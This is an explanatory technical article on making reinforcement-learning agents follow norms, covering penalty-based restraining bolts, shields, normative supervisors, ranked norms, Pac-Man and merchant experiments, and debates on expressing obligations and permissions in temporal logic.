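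De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because they ended each episode as soon as the agent had satisfied the formula. That works for a task such as clearing the bricks, but a norm of the form "always, if q then p" is satisfied from the first step. Their framework also allows a label that marks the end of an episode, so that the bolt gives its reward only once. With discounting, the agent then does better by finishing early. But an agent that breaks the norm once loses that reward, so further violations bring no added penalty.

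### Penalising violations

The remedy that Neufeld and colleagues propose is the normative restraining bolt. It replaces each compliance specification with the corresponding violation specification ψᵢ, and each reward with a penalty:

R′ = R(s, a) − sum of rᵢ over every i whose automaton reaches an accepting state in this step

The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed "p is obligatory" as "if p fails, a sanction follows". An agent under such a penalty receives nothing for complying, so it cannot earn more by making the run longer. For the merchant in the example, cutting the tree now incurs a penalty of rγ⁴, and nothing else changes. Obeying is better than cutting if r > 103.14, which matches the published bound but is now correctly derived. Raising r further never makes another of the four policies better than obeying, because staying with the bandits is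 worth −10.3 whatever the penalty, and each step of delay reduces the 75.4 that the merchant can earn by obeying.

The automaton restarts after each violation, so a second offence receives the same penalty as the first. In the 2025 paper behind the Robohub article, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove that, with these repeated penalties, if a single policy is optimal for every norm's penalties taken separately, it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. Discounting gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70 together, so the agent would choose the two later ones.

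Neufeld and colleagues' "early" case, in which the merchant met its sunset deadline, used a penalty of 50 for this violation specification:

ψ = ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

A merchant still on the road at sunset incurs the penalty then and has no further reason to hurry, because the penalty is the same whether it arrives a minute late or never. Restarting the automaton does not give it one, because the duty begins again only at home. A merchant at home after dark, however, breaks the rule again at every step, because the trigger and the deadline are then both true.

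Penalties can also make an agent idle. In the 2025 experiments, every route to the market led through a dangerous area. When the only norm was a ban on entering such areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. It stayed because the penalties for the trip would have exceeded the reward, whereas the loitering merchant earned extra by waiting.

### How large the penalty must be

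For the hospital robot, a few lines of arithmetic give the smallest penalty that works. Let c be the penalty for leaving with an unreported waking. At (door, pending), the robot compares:

Q(leave) = 10 − c

Q(report) = −1 + 10 − 0.1c = 9 − 0.1c

Reporting is better if 0.9c > 1, so c must exceed 1.11. The threshold is slightly above 1, the reward lost by reporting, because one report in ten fails and the robot then incurs the penalty anyway. At (door, clear), leaving is worth 10 and reporting is worth 9 for any c, so above the threshold the robot reports wakings and nothing else.

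A robot without access to the automaton's state has to treat all its arrivals at the door alike. The bolt can still penalise the right runs, but the robot cannot tell in advance which ones they are:

V(never report) = 10 − 0.2c

V(always report) = 9 − 0.02c

For the robot without memory, always reporting is better than never reporting if 0.18c > 1, which means c must exceed 5.56. Above that value, it reports on every run, whether or not anybody woke. When c is between 1.11 and 5.56, it reports nothing, while the robot with memory reports every waking.

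The penalty has to exceed the cost of complying divided by how much complying reduces the probability of a violation. This threshold is 1/0.9 with memory and 1/0.18 without. If half of all reports failed, the threshold with memory would rise to 2. Discounting raises it too, because a report also delays the reward for leaving. With γ = 0.9, the robot with memory needs a penalty above 2.20.

The hospital could choose a very large c, since its robot has to cross the ward. But suppose the robot could stay where it is and earn nothing. Even its best policy on the ward leaves an unreported waking in 2 per cent of runs, so a crossing is worth 9.8 − 0.02c, and the robot stays put once c exceeds 490. The same happened to the merchant that circled near its home. If an agent cannot do its job without some risk of a violation, a large enough penalty will stop it from working.

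In larger environments, nobody can work out the thresholds by hand. Neufeld and colleagues chose penalties by trial and error in their 2024 paper. Their 2025 paper gives an algorithm that computes the smallest sufficient penalties.

### Neural networks and Pac-Man

Tables of Q-values work for a merchant on a small map, but the product MDP soon has too many states to store. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) therefore combines normative restraining bolts with two neural-network methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a description of the state and estimates the Q-value of each action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much it can change in one update. In both methods, the network also receives each automaton's state as extra inputs, with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for each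 of the others.

The method was tested in a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with a maze of 5 by 18 cells, 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, loses 1 point per step, and loses 500 if a ghost catches him. Two power pellets make the ghosts harmless for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

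The main norms concern the ghosts. The "vegan" norm forbids Pacman from eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" set adds permission to eat the blue ghost. The "hungry" norm is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. It conflicts with the vegan norm, and the tests included the two norms separately and together.

To find the penalties, Neufeld and colleagues ran an automated search with 100 trials for each set of norms. Each trial took penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with them and played 1,000 games with each policy. The program then computed a mark for the trial:

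mark = average reward / highest possible reward + sum of bʷ × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum runs over the norms, and w is a norm's rank. With b = 10, avoiding violations of the hungry norm counted a hundred times as much as the game score, and avoiding violations of the vegetarian norm counted ten times as much as the score. For the vegan norm alone, the search found a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the points a ghost is worth. Larger penalties reduced violations and scores until both levelled off. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains 500 policies takes about 2,500 core-hours.

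With the penalties fixed, they trained 20 new policies for each setting and played 10,000 games with each. For the agent without norms, the violations in the table are the ghosts it ate.

| Norms | Method | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
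| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |

The vegan agents almost never broke their norm, and their scores fell only modestly. The DQN agent gave up ghosts worth about 742 points per game, but its score fell by only 621 points, partly because it won more often. The vegetarian results are harder to judge from violations alone. PPO had fewer violations than DQN, but it ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, against 1.90 for DQN, and scored 251 points less. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. The agent is penalised for violations but gets no credit for using a permission, so if it is unsure which ghost it faces, it does best to leave both alone.

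PPO and DQN differed more when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted. The hungry norm had priority, so the right behaviour was to eat exactly one ghost early on. PPO came close, with 1.03 ghosts and 0.036 missed deadlines per game, and won 82 per cent of its games. DQN ate 0.09 ghosts and missed the deadline 0.41 times per game, and won 18 per cent. These figures imply that in at least half its games DQN neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, the score that sets the hungry norm's deadline. It broke neither norm in those games, because an agent that plays badly enough never reaches the deadline.

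In two of the comparisons, Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with published figures for earlier methods that plan corrections with a logic program. Those methods had 0.06 and 0.19 violations of the vegan norm per game, well above the bolts' 0.005 to 0.009. On the vegetarian norms they had 0.03 and 0.05, about the same as the bolts. The bolts used more training but, unlike the other methods, did not need a model of the game.

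Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game, but still gave them the automaton states directly. These agents learned the vegan norm as well as before, with 0.0009 violations per game. They broke the vegetarian norms about twice as often as the agents given a list of features, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. With the hungry norm alone, they missed the deadline 0.14 times per game and won 65 per cent of games.

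Training on images failed for every set of norms that combined the hungry norm with a ban on eating ghosts. The agent is penalised immediately for eating a ghost, but is penalised for not eating one only when the score reaches 100, long after the decisions that led to the violation. Neufeld and colleagues hope to adapt reward shaping, which gives an agent part of its reward for progress along the way. De Giacomo and colleagues used it to speed up learning with the original bolt, but that agent was trying to satisfy a formula, whereas an agent with a normative bolt only has violations to avoid.

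## Blocking actions and ranking rules

With a penalty, the hospital robot can still break the rule whenever doing so earns more reward overall, so the designer has to find a penalty that makes reporting worthwhile without stopping the robot from working. Some methods avoid this search by removing forbidden actions before the agent can choose them. Others record violations separately from reward and prioritize avoiding them over earning reward.

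### Shields

A shield is a component that removes or replaces actions too likely to break a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to build one automatically from a temporal formula and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so a designer can use it with an agent that stores Q-values in a table or one that uses a neural network. Shielding also improved learning in most of the paper's experiments.

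A shield that tolerates no risk would be useless on the ward because it would block crossing, the only action available at the start. Crossing can lead to (door, pending), where a patient has woken and neither action is safe, since leaving at once breaks the rule and even a report can fail.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead compares each action's safety with that of the safest action available. A setting δ between 0 and 1 determines how strict the shield is. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The agent always has a move because the shield never blocks the safest action.

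On the ward, a shield with δ = 1 blocks leaving at (door, pending) and allows both leaving and reporting at (door, clear), where leaving earns the robot more reward. The robot therefore reports only when a duty is pending, without anyone having to choose a penalty.

With a δ below 1, the tolerance applies to each decision separately, so small losses can compound. If an agent gives up 5 per cent of its best chance of compliance at each of ten decisions, its overall chance can fall to about 60 per cent of the best possible (0.95¹⁰).

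The main drawback of a shield is that it needs a model of the environment, because a program can't find the safest action without knowing at least roughly where each action leads. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that this is unavoidable if the state of the environment determines what the agent may do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* reduces the work by modelling only the parts of the environment that matter for safety, but large applications remain difficult.

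### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) filter actions without a model of what happens next. At each step, the agent sends the supervisor its current state and available actions. The supervisor translates these into facts, and its theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives which actions the norms forbid. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. When the norms change, the designer can edit the rules without retraining the agent.

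Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. On the ward this happens after a failed report, when the robot can only leave. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". It takes each action in turn, adds the assumption that this action is obligatory, and counts how many norms the prover applies and how many it marks as defeated:

score(a) = norms applied − norms defeated

The actions with the highest score go to the policy, and the supervisor saves a report of the violation with the time and the state. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) say in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that the score was inspired by a principle discussed by Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

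The score ignores how serious each violation is. Suppose a car can either hit a pedestrian, which breaks one rule, or cross a solid line and sound its horn at night, which breaks two. If no other rules apply, the scores are −1 and −2, and the supervisor recommends hitting the pedestrian. To change this recommendation, a designer has to write the rules so that the more serious act breaks more of them.

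Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in a Pac-Man maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. They took a policy that had learned to eat ghosts, added the supervisor after training, and played 1,000 games with each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
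| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, 0.79 orange |
| Eat no ghosts and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Under the first ban, Pac-Man lost the points for eating ghosts but won almost as many games. Nearly all the remaining violations occurred when frightened ghosts closed in on him from both sides. Neufeld and colleagues prove that he is forced to break the ban only in this situation and when a ghost blocks his way out of a dead end. Their 2021 test of the same ban recorded no violations, but it covered only 100 games and could easily have missed such cases.

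### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The supervisor cannot keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where ghosts might trap him, because entering the corridor breaks no norm. It intervenes only when the next action would break a norm, and by then every available action may break one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a self-driving car on a road that runs through private property. If the car learns of the ban only at the boundary, it has to turn back and find another route, although it could have taken a legal one from the start.

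The designer can try to prevent such situations with additional norms, but the last two rows of the table show how this can fail. In the second-to-last row, Pac-Man may not touch power pellets, so he can never eat a ghost. He could still win, but rarely did. The ban created four more places where ghosts could trap him. The policy had also learned its Q-values without the supervisor, so they did not reflect blocked actions. When the supervisor removed the best action, the second best was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could then remain stuck until a ghost caught him. In the last row, the forbidden areas also contained food that he needed to win.

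Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the agent should be able to plan ahead to avoid violations. A shield that calculates the probability of an eventual violation does this, but it would need a model of how the ghosts move.

### A limit on the probability of a violation

A hospital that cannot prevent every unreported waking might decide how many it will accept. Suppose it allows them in at most 5 per cent of runs and wants the robot to earn as much as possible within that limit. Let x be the probability that the robot reports at (door, pending) and y the probability that it reports at (door, clear). Then:

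P(violation) = 0.2 × [(1 − x) + 0.1x] = 0.2 − 0.18x

Expected cost of reporting = 0.2x + 0.8y

Needless reports reduce the robot's earnings without reducing violations, so y should be 0. The limit requires 0.2 − 0.18x ≤ 0.05, which gives x ≥ 0.15/0.18 = 5/6. Useful reports also reduce earnings, so the best x is exactly 5/6. The robot then reports five out of six wakings and earns 9.83 on average, slightly more than the 9.80 it earns if it reports them all.

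A standard MDP always has an optimal policy that never chooses at random, but a limit of this kind can make random choices worthwhile. A penalty cannot reliably produce the same behaviour. The robot reports no wakings when the penalty is below 1.11 and every waking when it is above. At exactly 1.11, all values of x are equally good, so nothing makes the robot choose 5/6.

The limit is a questionable way to express a duty. Of the 5 per cent of runs that end in a violation, a third result from failed reports. In the other two thirds, the robot could have reported the waking and chose not to, because it violates the duty as often as the limit permits. The 5 per cent is also an average that includes runs in which nobody wakes. When a patient does wake, there is a 25 per cent chance that no nurse hears of it. A hospital that objects to deliberate violations can force the robot to report every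 waking by setting the limit at 2 per cent, the lowest violation rate the robot can achieve.

Shields can enforce such limits too. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers worlds whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within some range. Its shield uses a function β that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a simplified world state and an automaton state. At the start, β can be at most the limit p. On the ward, β could be 0.05 at the start and 0.25 at (door, pending). The paper proves that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that every policy the shield permits stays within p, whatever the true probabilities in the range are.

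### Separate values for reward and compliance

An agent can also learn to foresee violations from experience, without a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld defines a second reward function, the non-compliance function R_N(s, a), which equals a fixed negative number p if the prover derives that a is forbidden in s, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function for its ordinary reward and another for R_N. Alcaraz interprets a value of 0 in the second Q-function as no violations and −n as n violations, which holds for p = −1 without discounting. Neufeld calls a policy "ethical" if no other policy has a higher value under R_N in any state, and "ethical-optimal" if it also earns the most ordinary reward among ethical policies.

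She tests two ways to combine the Q-functions. Linear scalarisation adds them, with a weight w on violations, and picks the action with the highest sum. Like Alcaraz's taxi, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning compares violations first and reward second. It treats all violation values above a threshold C as equal to C. On the ward, with p = −1, the violation values at (door, pending) are −1 for leaving and −0.1 for reporting. The robot reports if C = 0 but leaves if C = −1, because both actions then count as −1 and reward decides.

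Neufeld proves that the size of p does not affect which policies are ethical. Multiplying p by ten multiplies the violation value of every policy by ten, so the policies stay in the same order. The lexicographic method therefore works with a penalty of any size. The weighted sum still requires a large enough w, since doubling w has the same effect as doubling p. On the ward, with p = −1, w has to exceed 1.11, the earlier threshold for the penalty.

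Her first experiment used a Pac-Man grid of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, 11 food pellets and one power pellet. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent, and under the constitutive norms, eating the ghost violated this duty. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games, with and without the supervisor as an additional filter.

| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
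|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Both norm-guided methods learned the same policy, so they share a row. The norm-guided agent ate a sixth as many ghosts as the ordinary agent and scored almost as many points. Adding the supervisor to the ordinary agent prevented every violation but made it play much worse. Adding the supervisor to the norm-guided agent gave the best score and the most victories, with a single violation, when the ghost ran into Pac-Man just as he ate the power pellet. Since the supervisor removed almost all of the norm-guided agent's violations, most of them must have been avoidable at the last step. The agent had probably not learned accurate values for every situation.

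In the larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld replaced the table of Q-values with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The scalarised agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game, the ordinary agent with a supervisor 0.043, and the combination 0.021. The lexicographic agent with C = 0 stayed where it started, because it had no chance of breaking the norm there. Putting compliance strictly first had the same effect here as a very large penalty.

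### Weighing norms that conflict

The prover in Neufeld's method settles conflicts before the agent learns anything, so the parent who speeds with a dying child in the car receives no penalty. Neufeld considers this right when the conflict is beyond the agent's control. But an agent whose own choices led to the conflict also receives no penalty, so it has no reason to avoid such conflicts.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, by Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, assigns a cost to the norm that gives way. They represent each norm as a temporal formula with a weight w. If the agent can't satisfy all its norms together, every policy satisfies the full set with probability 0, so that probability no longer helps it to choose. Their agent can therefore suspend norms. At each step it picks an ordinary action and decides for every norm whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton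 of a suspended norm stays in its current state and ignores the new labels, and the agent incurs the cost w. It looks for the policy with the lowest expected total:

violation cost = sum over all steps t of γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at t)

The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, which it shares with a person who moves about and makes messes. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt somebody who is talking (5), not to be damaged (200) and not to let people be injured (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran four scenarios:

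- With only the cleaning norm, perfect compliance is impossible because the battery runs down. The robot cleans for as long as it can and suspends the norm while it recharges.
- A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming costs 200, so the robot waits.
- Broken glass would damage the robot and injure the person, who enters the room with probability 0.125 per step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up at a cost of 200.
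- The robot can warn the person about the glass, who may be on the phone. Interrupting the call and leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96. The robot gives the warning and doesn't clean up.

These choices look sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor. The 100 is the penalty for a room that stays dirty forever, 1/(1 − 0.99). With a discount factor of 0.995, this penalty would be 200, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would damage itself to clear the glass. Changing the discount factor can therefore change how two norms compare, even if their weights stay the same.

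The method also requires the transition probabilities, and someone still has to choose the weights. The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, each ordinary action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, one for every combination of norms to keep and suspend.

### One objective for each norm

Ordered normative restraining bolts calculate the weights from a ranking. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) define such a bolt as a labelling function, a list of violation specifications and an order of priority among them. The designer ranks the norms without specifying how much more one matters than another.

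The agent still acts in the product MDP, but its reward becomes a vector with one entry for each norm and one for the task:

R⃗ = [−V₁, …, −Vₙ, R]

Vᵢ is 1 when the agent breaks norm i and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a Q-function for each entry and picks the action with the highest weighted sum, where the task has weight 1 and norm i has weight rᵢ. If the weights match the penalties of an ordinary normative restraining bolt, the sum equals that bolt's reward.

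A policy is maximally compliant if it is optimal for every norm from every state. Such a policy exists if every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms' separate Q-functions. Suppose the hospital adds a second norm that forbids the robot to transmit anything near the door. At (door, pending), reporting is optimal for the first norm and leaving is optimal for the second. No action is optimal for both, so there is no maximally compliant policy.

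With a ranking, the agent does not need this condition. It first finds the policies with the fewest expected discounted violations of the top norm, then the best of those for the second norm, and so on. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan call the result a prioritised compliance policy and prove that one always exists. If the duty to report ranks first, the robot reports at (door, pending). At (door, clear), both actions lead to the same expected violations of the duty, so the robot follows the ban on transmissions and leaves.

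### Computing the weights

A weighted sum lets an agent trade one norm off against another, so the weights must be large enough that the prioritised policy scores highest. The algorithm first runs convex hull value iteration, a version of the backward calculation used for ordinary values. For each state, it stores all the value vectors that are best for some choice of weights, instead of a single number. To compute them, it averages the vectors of the possible next states for each action and adds the reward vector. It then pools the results for all actions and discards every vector that is not best for any choice of weights.

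For the hospital robot with its original rule, each vector has two entries, expected violations (as a negative number) and expected reward:

| State | Vectors kept | Vector discarded |
|---|---|---|
| (door, pending) | (−1, 10) for leaving, (−0.1, 9) for reporting | None |
| (door, clear) | (0, 10) for leaving | (0, 9) for reporting |
| start | (−0.2, 10) and (−0.02, 9.8) | None |

The prioritised policy is the one with −0.02. A linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear conditions, then finds the smallest weights for which this policy beats all the others by a small margin ε. Here there is one weight and one condition:

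−0.02r + 9.8 ≥ −0.2r + 10 + ε

This gives r ≥ (0.2 + ε)/0.18, or just above 1.11, the threshold found by hand for the penalty.

The calculation is slow on larger problems, because the number of vectors can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. For one of the merchant's maps with two norms, it took about two and a half hours on a server processor. Like ordinary value iteration, it also uses the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model to choose the weights, even though the agent can then train without one. If the world is small enough for the calculation, the designer can already read the best policy from the stored vectors, so the training adds little.

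### The merchant's priorities

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested the method on the merchant. In the first case, its top priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant had circled near its home. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and arrived before sunset. It stayed out of a second dangerous area, although the path through that one offered more resources.

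The second case combined the ban with a duty for the merchant to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. A setting forced it to keep moving towards the market. The merchant handed over its goods in the area it could not avoid and stayed out of the other. The third case concerned a ban on extracting wood.

| Case | Norm | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market before sunset (first priority) | 15.5 |
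| Conflict | Stay out of dangerous areas (second priority) | 57.5 |
| Duty after a violation | Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Duty after a violation | Hand over goods when attacked there | 67.7 |
| Change of norms | Do not extract wood | 88.1 |

The weights do not measure how important the norms are. In the first case, the more important norm has the smaller weight, probably because a merchant that stays at home after dark breaks the sunset norm at every step, so a small weight adds up. The same ban on dangerous areas has a weight of 57.5 in one case and 2.9 in another, because the merchant has different alternatives. So nobody can infer the ranking from the weights, and a designer can't reuse them on a new map.

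### Adding and suspending norms

Since each norm has its own Q-function, the designer can suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to zero, and restore it later. The designer may have to solve a new linear program for the other weights, but does not have to run convex hull value iteration again. In the third case study, extracting wood was banned, but after 15 steps a permission allowed it when the merchant was carrying none. The merchant left the first tree alone, extracted wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

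However, an agent that suspends a norm does not always behave like one that never had it. The Q-functions predict the results of taking an action and then following the learned policy, which obeys the norm. Suppose valuable ore lies two cells inside a dangerous area. The reward estimate for the first step into the area leaves out the ore, because under the learned policy the merchant would then turn back. Suspending the ban does not change that estimate, so the merchant may still see no benefit in entering. It would need more training to discover the ore. This problem could not appear in the case study, because the permission there concerned a single action with an immediate reward.

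### Later violations count for less

The guarantee for maximally compliant policies covers only the discounted count of violations. With γ = 0.9, this can differ greatly from the actual number:

| When the agent breaks the norm | Actual violations | Discounted count |
|---|---|---|
| Now (step 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Steps 10 and 11 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Steps 10, 11 and 12 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Every step from 22 onwards | Unlimited | 0.98 |

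By this count, a maximally compliant agent would choose to break the norm forever from step 22 over breaking it once now. The theorem is correct, but few people would say that agent violates the norm least.

A ranking can make the problem worse, because any improvement on the top norm outweighs everything below it. Suppose the merchant must cross a dangerous area but can delay the crossing from step 10 to step 11 by trampling a farmer's field. The delay reduces the discounted count of violations of the top norm from 0.35 to 0.31. If the norm against trampling fields ranks second, the prioritised policy tramples the field, so the merchant breaks two norms instead of one.

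Kasenberg and Scheutz considered two alternatives to discounting. An agent could minimise its average violation cost per step over an infinite run, but then temporary violations would not matter, since any finite number of them averages out to zero. It could also plan for a fixed number of steps, but it would ignore everything after the last one. They suggest that some combination might work better. For a robot whose runs always end, such as the one in the hospital, the designer can set γ to 1 so that every violation in a run counts equally.

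## Permissions and duties that follow a violation

Penalties, shields and rankings all need a description of the behaviour that breaks a norm, usually a temporal formula over labels. Logicians disagree about whether such a formula can state the norm itself or only pick out the runs that comply with it. The difference matters most for permissions, which nobody can violate, and for duties that arise only because an agent has broken another duty.

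### A privacy law in temporal logic

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. His example is an invented Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

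Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection but does not make the collection permitted. The company therefore never had permission to collect the medical information and has broken Section 3. Governatori presented the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them agreed.

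He then translates the Act into LTL. A ban on p becomes "always not p". If a permission is the absence of a ban, it becomes the negation of that formula, which is "eventually p":

| Meaning in the Act | Formula |
|---|---|
| Without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) |
| With an order, collecting it is permitted | order → ◇personal |
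| If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | G¬personal → G¬medical |
| If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | ◇personal → ◇medical |

The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. The company's run satisfies all four formulas. Because the company collected personal information, G¬personal is false. The third formula is therefore true whatever the company does with medical information, so the ban on medical information no longer has any effect.

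The translation also counts innocent conduct as a violation. A company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it and never collects medical information violates the last formula, which requires medical information to be collected eventually. The translation likewise turns a court order into a duty to collect. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, use another example to make the same objection to software that checks business processes.

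Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They sort the runs with three formulas, given here in a slightly shortened form:

Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))

Weakly compliant: ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G(¬order ∧ personal → ◇destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)

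Violating: ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of the formulas, and the company's run is a violation, as the lawyers said. The formulas set no time limit for the destruction, though Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a real law would.

Governatori had conceded that his paradox defeats only one translation. He accepted that somebody could work out which runs are legal and write formulas to fit, but considered this useless because someone must do the legal reasoning first. The three formulas are open to that criticism. In the Act, the ban on collecting medical information depends on whether the collector may collect personal information. In the formulas it depends directly on the court order, because Alechina and colleagues had worked out that an order is the only source of that permission. If parliament later allowed collection with a person's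 consent, somebody would have to rewrite all three formulas.

A program can do this reasoning, however. Neufeld and colleagues used a theorem prover to do it for the merchant whose permission to pick up wood implied permission to cut it. That case has the same structure as in Section 3. When the norms change, the designer edits them and runs the program again.

### Why no formula can stand for an obligation

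In the same 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues side with Alechina and colleagues on describing compliant runs, but prove that LTL cannot express the obligation itself. Suppose some LTL formula Ob(p, q) did both jobs. It would mean "p is obligatory when q", and a run would satisfy it exactly when the run complies with O(p|q). The proof then has five steps:

1. At least one run complies with at least one obligation O(p|q).
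2. That run satisfies Ob(p, q), because satisfying the formula and complying with the obligation amount to the same thing.
3. The negation, ¬Ob(p, q), means "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
4. Nobody can violate a permission, so the run complies with this one too.
5. The run therefore also satisfies ¬Ob(p, q), which is a contradiction.

Few people would dispute step 1, since a set of norms that no run can obey is of little use. Step 5 is more doubtful. The supposition equates satisfaction with compliance for obligations, and step 5 extends this to a permission, although the paper defines compliance only for obligations. One might instead treat "p is not obligatory" as a fact about the rules, like "this road has no speed limit". Drivers neither comply with that fact nor fail to, so on this reading the proof would stop at step 3. In their survey article in *Normative Multi-Agent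 Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe regulative norms as "norms that can be violated", which would exclude permissions.

The proof also uses nothing specific to time. It works for any language in which a run never satisfies both a formula and its negation, so a more expressive temporal logic would not help. It mainly shows that compliance behaves differently from truth, since a run can comply with both a duty and a permission to ignore that duty, even though the two cannot both be in force. Neufeld and colleagues make this point in a remark after the proof.

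Their conclusion holds even for someone who rejects step 5. Two hospitals might each have a robot that reports every waking, though only one hospital requires it. If the robots' runs go the same way, their traces are identical. "Robots must report wakings" is then true in one hospital and false in the other, but any formula over woke, report and exit has the same truth value in both. The designer could add a label for "a duty to report is in force", but a person or a theorem prover would have to determine when it holds.

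*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) adds operators for violations to a temporal logic. In this logic, an agent is forbidden to do something if doing it leads to a violation at every possible next step. The agent has a duty to act before a deadline if, among other conditions, missing the deadline brings a violation. Oddly, under these definitions, a duty to do two things by a deadline does not imply a duty to do each of them, and an agent cannot have two duties with different deadlines at the same time.

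### Permissions as exceptions

A temporal formula can only divide runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so a permission has to appear as a change in which runs count as violations. In their 2024 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues use permissions only as exceptions to obligations and bans. They note that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā recognises no other kind of permission.

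One way to encode an exception is to put it inside the condition of the rule. A duty O(p) with a permission to omit p when q holds becomes O(p|¬q). The ban on proceeding at a red light, with its exception for safe right turns, becomes:

G(red_light ∧ ¬(turn_right ∧ safe) → ¬proceed)

Writing exceptions into the rules themselves is correct, but every new exception means editing an old rule. Exempting ambulances from 30 traffic bans takes 30 edits, and withdrawing the exemption when the siren is off takes 30 more. In defeasible deontic logic, the designer can add new rules and leave the old ones unchanged. Neufeld and colleagues call collecting all the exceptions to a norm tedious but not impossible, and their algorithms automate it.

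The other way is to leave the ban alone and add a reward that cancels the penalty. For the merchant, who may cut a tree only when carrying no wood, Neufeld and colleagues use this pair:

◇(at_tree ∧ extract): −100

◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood): +100

If the merchant has no wood when it cuts a tree, it satisfies both formulas and receives zero in total. If it already has wood, it receives only the penalty. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

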